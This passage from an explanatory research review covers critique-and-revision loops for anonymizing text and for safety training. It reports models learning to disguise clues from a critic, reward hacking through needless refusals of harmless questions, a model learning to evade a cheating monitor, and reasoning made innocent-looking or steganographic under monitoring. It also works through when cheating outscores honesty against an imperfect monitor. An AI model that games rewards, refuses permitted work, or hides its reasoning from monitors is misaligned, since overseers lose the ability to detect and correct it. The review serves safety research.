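The adversarial loop left less information behind, but it checked only for the same eight kinds of fact as before. Its critic never tried to guess a patient's test results or medical history, so nothing prompted the reviser to remove them. The 47% therefore partly reflects an incomplete list, and doesn't show how well the loop removed the kinds of fact it checked for.

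Synthetic rewriting did much better on conversations than on patient profiles. The model wrote each profile to fit a particular exam question and answer, which kept it close to the original patient. The conversations had no such constraint, but their mix of topics drifted from that of the real ones.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a person's record, whatever else they know. It does this by adding calibrated noise, in this case while the model trains on the original records. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any possible output:

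P(output if the record is included) ≤ e^ε × P(output if the record is left out)

A small ε means including the record hardly changes the system's output. At ε = 3, including it makes any given output at most about 20 times as likely.

With ε = 1024, the weakest setting Xin and colleagues report, the share of information an attacker could infer from the synthetic patient profiles fell from 48% to 10%. The attacker could infer more from the three known facts alone, so the matched record was practically useless.

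The noise also made the profiles useless for answering the exam questions. A model using them answered 42% correctly, compared with 61% using profiles written without the noise and 44% with no profile. The profiles' coherence fell from 3.48 to 2.23 out of 5. One profile written at ε = 3 reports that an examination found no abnormalities, then lists several.

The guarantee also means little at ε = 1024, where e^ε has 445 digits. The protection at that setting presumably came from the noise damaging the text. Xin and colleagues tested only one way of applying differential privacy and caution that better ones may exist.

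### Readers who search the web

An attacker may also look for evidence elsewhere. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that widely available models with web search could link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. The interviews came from a public dataset released by Anthropic. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on records from the Netflix Prize, a film-rating competition. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

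*AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that tests of language-model anonymizers have used readers without web access. One exception is a study by Li, Wen and Li (2026), *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*. They took 53 interviews from the Anthropic dataset that an agent had already linked to a person or small group, anonymized them in several ways, and had three models with web search try to make the link again. They also measured how much a researcher could still learn from each interview about the person's background and views.

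| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the new system | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, most noise | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, least noise | 4–10 | 59.3% |

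The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, versions built on different models. All the methods may look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose interviews on which an attack had already succeeded, and a second attack might have failed in a few cases even without any editing.

AURA first has a web-searching model read each interview and add anything else that could identify the person to the usual list of eight facts. It then uses the adversarial loop to find risky passages, writes several replacements for each, and keeps the safest. When the researchers limited AURA to the original eight facts, the attackers identified between 3 and 14 people, about as many as with the ordinary loop. The gain in privacy therefore came mainly from expanding the list of facts to protect.

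Replacing only the risky passages seems to have kept the text more useful. With the same list and model, AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more useful content than the ordinary loop, though the plausible range is 0.1 to 12.7 points. Li and colleagues also warn that a stronger model could identify people these attackers missed.

### Training a model against its own critic

The best anonymizers have often depended on models that run on a company's servers, so people had to send that company the text they wanted to keep private. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, used examples produced by GPT-4o to train an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run locally, as both critic and reviser.

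Three rounds of rewriting cut GPT-4's accuracy from 62.5% to 26.3% on comments by invented people. On a harder set, where the clues were in the context rather than in obvious keywords, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 50.5%. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters stopped improving sooner.

One of their examples shows how a rewrite can change a clue without removing it. The line "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" suggests that the writer is a software developer. A paraphrasing model changed "code" to "program", which reveals just as much. "Glitches" in place of "faulty code" still suggests a technical background. The trained model wrote "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which removes the clue but also loses most of the humor.

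Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, went further by using reinforcement learning. Their model writes several versions of each text and learns to favour those with the highest reward. A fixed copy of the model from before this training acts as the critic, and the privacy part of the reward is:

privacy = 0.7 × (share of facts the critic can't confidently guess) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence in its guesses)

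Suppose the critic can guess one of two facts, with confidence 0.6. The score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47. If a rewrite lowers that confidence to 0.3, the score rises to 0.56, so the model gets credit for partial progress. Without the confidence term, training barely reduced leakage.

The full reward also gives usefulness a small weight, and rejects rewrites that are much too short, much too long or not useful enough. The researchers added the minimum length because the model had learned to avoid revealing anything by writing almost empty texts.

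The final reader's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 19.5% on one set of comments and from 78.1% to 33.2% on the other. These were the lowest accuracies of any method compared, but the rewrites lost a lot of content. They scored 0.42 and 0.36 for preserved meaning, where the original text scores 1.

One variant of the reward penalized only the critic's correct guesses, so the model could avoid the penalty by disguising clues. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that the model learned to keep a revealing clue and reword it just enough for the critic to guess wrong. A stronger reader could still recover the fact from 43.0% of the harder comments, compared with 37.7% under the normal reward. On the easier comments, the rates were closer, at 25.2% and 23.4%.

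This is the clearest case in these studies of a model learning to disguise clues instead of removing them. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because rewrites under the variant also scored higher on usefulness, 0.84 against 0.77 on the harder comments. The model may have edited less, which would leave more clues even without any disguise. Counting the disguised clues would help separate the two explanations.

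The normal reward penalizes every confident guess, right or wrong, so misleading the critic brings no benefit, as it can under the leakage formula.

More precise criticism may also help. In *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the critic lays out its reasoning step by step, and the reviser also receives a list of the words that contributed most to the guess. With GPT-4o as both reviser and final reader, the reader's accuracy on one dataset fell from 70.6% to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the original loop. On another dataset the original loop did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 25.7% compared with 26.7%. A separate part of the system lowers accuracy by making the reading model decline to answer, but the private facts stay in the text.

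### From private facts to hazardous knowledge

None of these studies tested the method on dangerous instructions. Its main advantage should carry over, because polite wording is less likely to get past a critic that tries to recover the secret than one that judges tone. But several features that make the method work for private facts are missing when the information is hazardous.

A procedure, unlike a person's age, has many parts, and somebody has to decide which of them a reader must not learn. The interview study suggests that this decision matters a great deal, because the critic protects only what it tries to guess. An evaluator could write new questions for each harmful draft, much as AURA extends its list for each interview, but the reviser might leave in anything the questions missed. Partial success would also be hard to score, because a revision that leaves in three steps out of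 four may be useless to one reader but enough for another who already knows the fourth.

Vague wording also hides a person better than it hides a method. Changing "Glendale" to "the United States" helps hide a writer because hundreds of millions of people live there. But a reader with the right background may be able to work out the rest of a method from a general description.

That background varies from reader to reader, and a web search can supply some of it. The abstract rewrite from earlier replaced a building's alarm code with "the year the building opened". A critic without web access might fail to recover the code and pass the rewrite, while one with a search tool could find it in seconds. A developer would therefore need to test hazardous rewrites with readers who can look things up, and compare the results with what the same readers can find without the text.

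The most serious difference is that the model may have learned the answer in training. A critic's failure to guess a stranger's age is reasonable evidence that the clues are gone, because the critic has no other source. A critic that learned a dangerous fact in training could keep producing it after the reviser has removed every trace. The loop would then never meet its stopping rule, and the reviser would keep cutting harmless text. If the critic refused to discuss the subject, the loop might treat the refusal as a failed guess and stop with the dangerous content still in the text. The reviser could also add dangerous facts of its own, as explained earlier.

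Finally, a private fact is usually incidental to what the writer wants to say. The comment about the left shark is just as funny if nobody can tell where its writer lived. Staab and colleagues mention an exception, a person who posts an email address so that strangers can write to them. No anonymized version of that post would serve its purpose. Dual-use requests often have the same problem, because removing the harmful information would also remove what the user asked for.

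## What models learn from revised answers

Developers often train models on the texts that a critique loop produces, so a mistake in the loop can carry over into a model's later answers. A disguised answer that reaches one reader does limited harm, but a model that has learned from thousands of them could write new ones without the loop.

Developers can use the critique-and-revision loop in training in two ways. In fine-tuning, they collect requests with their revised answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a critic scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more common.

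### Copying revisions and raising a score

Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce answers like the revised ones. The model usually sees only the request and the revised answer, without the draft or the critique. If the revisions leave out a building's alarm code and give maintenance advice, the model learns to do that in its first answer, but if they replace the code with a hint, it learns to give hints.

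In the earlier illustration with 100 harmful drafts, about 25 of the texts the critic finally approved still contained disguised harmful content. A model that imitated those texts perfectly would give disguised harmful answers to about a quarter of similar requests, even though nothing in its training rewarded disguise.

Reinforcement learning can change the proportions. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. The best trade-off between that penalty and the critic's score is:

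p(after) ∝ p(before) × e^(score / β)

Here p is the probability of an answer, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose each point of score multiplies an answer's weight by nine, and overtly harmful answers score zero.

| | Overtly harmful | Disguised | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Only clean answers get a point | 12% | 2% | 86% |
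| Disguised answers get a point too | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Disguised answers get another half point for usefulness | 7% | 40% | 53% |

The model learns to avoid disguised harm when the critic detects it, but produces disguised answers more often when the critic misses it, especially if training also rewards those answers for being useful. Developers nearly always reward helpfulness along with safety, as OpenAI does in its safe-completion training.

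### Harmful text, learned disguise and retained knowledge

Concern about training on revised answers can refer to three separate claims:

- **The training text still carries harm.** Researchers can test this on the revisions alone, by checking what readers learn from them.
- **The model has learned to disguise harm.** This requires comparing its answers before and after training, using a judge that took no part in the training. Clean revisions can't rule it out if reinforcement learning follows, because the model then learns from answers it writes itself.
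- **The model has kept the knowledge but no longer offers it.** Its answers could then be entirely clean. The knowledge would matter only if somebody bypassed the model's training or retrained it.

None of the experiments below tests whether training on revised answers removes knowledge from a model, so retained knowledge is only a possibility here.

### Constitutional AI's second phase

Constitutional AI used both kinds of training. Bai and colleagues first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. When crowdworkers compared replies, they found this model less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm.

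Reinforcement learning came next:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. Another model judged which answer was less harmful according to a randomly chosen principle.
3. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI judgments and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness.
4. The fine-tuned model then learned to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

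This phase kept only the critic's part of the loop, without written critiques or rewrites of drafts. The resulting models were significantly less harmful in the crowdworkers' comparisons than both the fine-tuned model and the models trained on human feedback. They were almost never evasive.

The comparison with human feedback slightly favours the new method because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older models had learned from judgments that rewarded evasiveness, so this instruction probably lowered their scores. Crowdworkers could also have missed technical information that a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

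With too much training, some models became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. In one example, the model correctly rejects the idea that white people are superior, then assures the user of their worth and offers to listen.

Bai and colleagues attribute the reassurances to optimizing too hard for an imperfect score. The reassurances contain no hidden harm, so they are not evidence that revision disguises harmful content. They show that a model can learn to add phrases that score well even when those phrases have little to do with the request.

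The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned step by step, its confidence in every verdict was close to 100%, so they also limited that confidence to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

### Rewards for looking safe

More recent research measures how far a safety reward can diverge from the quality of the answers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model that was not involved in this training judged the results.

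For the smallest model, the reward rose throughout training while the judge's ratings fell by nearly one point on a ten-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of the model's answers as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the training and test questions were ambiguous. The largest model had a lower rate, 18.3%, but the judge still rated 54.9% of its answers worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

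Comparing answers with a reference answer made the reward more reliable. The largest model's reward hacking fell to 11.9%, and its average quality improved, although 26.4% of its answers still got worse. Yao and colleagues then added a check for keywords describing the image, which increased reward hacking at every model size. On a separate chart task, using a model to check the visual evidence reduced reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the different results to the model's check being more reliable than the keyword check, but the change of task could also have contributed.

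Much of this reward hacking consisted of refusing harmless questions, which replaced useful answers rather than disguising harmful ones. The reward encouraged this because a plain refusal already scored well, so disguising a harmful answer would have brought little benefit. A model has a stronger incentive to disguise harmful content when it must satisfy both the user and the safety critic.

### Training against a monitor

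Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a case of that conflict in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on. A monitor read each answer, and the training penalized those it flagged. With ordinary penalties, the model was still cheating at the end of most training runs.

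A calculation shows how this can happen. Cheating earns 3.5 points, and a flagged answer loses 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. This is less than an honest attempt, which earns about 1.25 on average after allowing for failed solutions and false alarms. With the same rate of false alarms, cheating earns more than honesty once the monitor catches less than 75% of it, so the model doesn't need a method that the monitor always misses.

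A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors, leaving no pattern for the model to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate. The real monitors made systematic mistakes, and the model learned to write answers that triggered them. This is direct evidence of learned concealment, though the model concealed cheating rather than hazardous information.

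The learned concealment also reduced the accuracy of judges not used in training. In three runs, the monitor judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A held-out judge may therefore share the critic's weaknesses.

Monitors that read the model's internal states had a similar problem. The model first found answers that the monitor already misjudged, and its internal states later changed in ways that made the monitor less reliable. Dropping flagged answers from the training data, instead of penalizing them, prevented this internal change but did not always stop the cheating.

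Better designs worked in some cases. Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems and chose a more capable judge. In a medical chat task, these changes stopped training from making the model more likely to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, with no loss of performance. In a biography task, the improved judge eliminated the extra invented facts that training had encouraged, but the improved internal monitor barely helped. Penalties can therefore teach a model to avoid bad behaviour, but they can also teach it to hide that behaviour if the monitor has gaps the model can find.

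### Penalizing visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check this "chain of thought" for misbehaviour as well as the answer. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a model against a second model that read its reasoning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

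Because of this risk, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of two models it released later that year, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models learned to obscure penalized content while still using it, including in situations outside their training.

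*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists two possible causes of harder-to-monitor reasoning besides direct penalties: badly specified rewards and accidentally showing the reasoning to the system that grades the answers. Rewarding only the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

It is uncertain how much training pressure on a model's reasoning would make that reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several released models during training, but found no clear evidence that it had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. In nearly all of OpenAI's follow-up experiments, more samples were under this pressure than in the training of any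 affected model, and the reasoning did not change substantially in the ways tested.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, still thinks training might have done some damage by removing rare but important statements, such as a model mentioning a harmful goal, without changing the average score. The group also reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. These incidents show that developers can apply such pressure unintentionally, but not that the affected models learned to hide anything.

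The damage may also be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become less informative and trained them to connect that reasoning more closely to their answers. This restored most or all of what monitors had lost.

The research on reasoning applies most directly to systems like *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, where one model writes a draft, a critique and a final answer in a single output. If training penalized harmful drafts, the model might learn to write harmless-looking drafts without making its final answers safer. The research applies less directly to a loop that trains only on revised answers.

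### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even revisions with no harmful content might have unwanted effects on a model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

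In another experiment, the teacher had a general tendency to behave badly. The student acquired that tendency from numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The original effect worked reliably only when teacher and student started from the same base model weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem that helps explain this. If two models share starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

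A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student start with weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is a small difference. Let J describe how small changes in the weights change the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is:

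d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the two models have different starting weights, the same J no longer describes both, and the argument fails. Even if they share starting weights, the argument covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear in the student's behaviour.

In many experiments the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden states. A student trained on the teacher's output learned to make a similar addition. When they removed the addition from the teacher, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent concepts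 differently, so a model learns much less from the traces another model leaves in the lists of numbers it writes.

### Whether paraphrasing stops the transfer

If a trait depends on the exact wording of the data, paraphrasing might remove it. Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases written by the biased teacher itself, a version of GPT-4.1 nano that had been told to love dolphins. It reworded sentences on unrelated subjects, and other models checked that the meaning stayed the same. Students trained on its paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

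The transfer was almost as strong, at 18.1 points, when the sentences criticised dolphins. For eagles, the corresponding figures were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The effects were small for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls. An accurate paraphrase can therefore pass on a preference that contradicts its content.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested paraphrasing as a remedy and found that traits still transferred in many cases. But they reworded only the instructions around each problem and left the teacher's answers unchanged, so the result is little evidence about paraphrasing the answers. Penalizing the student for moving away from its original behaviour early in training worked better. On mathematics problems, this cut the average rise in the chance of naming the target animal from 3.32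 to 0.85 percentage points, with almost the same improvement in mathematics.

A stricter test would have an unbiased model paraphrase every answer. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), deliberately corrupted training data kept its effect even after another model had paraphrased every sample, so paraphrasing isn't a reliable way to clean a dataset. The effect also passed between different models, but the study modified the original subliminal learning method, so it doesn't show that ordinary subliminal learning crosses between models.

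Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small addition to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. One student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 97.9% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in only about 13% when it had none.

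There is also some doubt about what these students learn. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if every teacher loves the animal in question, the tests can't distinguish a learned preference from a tendency to bring up the animal. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the transfer of harmful tendencies in the smaller models they studied.

A critique loop can easily meet the shared-base condition, because developers often train a model on revisions written by a closely related one. In Constitutional AI, for example, the reviser usually complied with harmful requests, and the student was a pre-trained model, probably the same one the reviser was built from. The student could in principle have picked up some of the reviser's willingness to comply through harmless revisions, although it still became less harmful than the reviser overall.

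None of these studies tested that possibility, and transferring a tendency is different from transferring hazardous information. Training on a list of numbers might make a student model more willing to help with something dangerous, but these studies provide no evidence that it can teach the student a procedure it doesn't already know. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For a critique loop, that means testing the reviser as well as reading its revisions.
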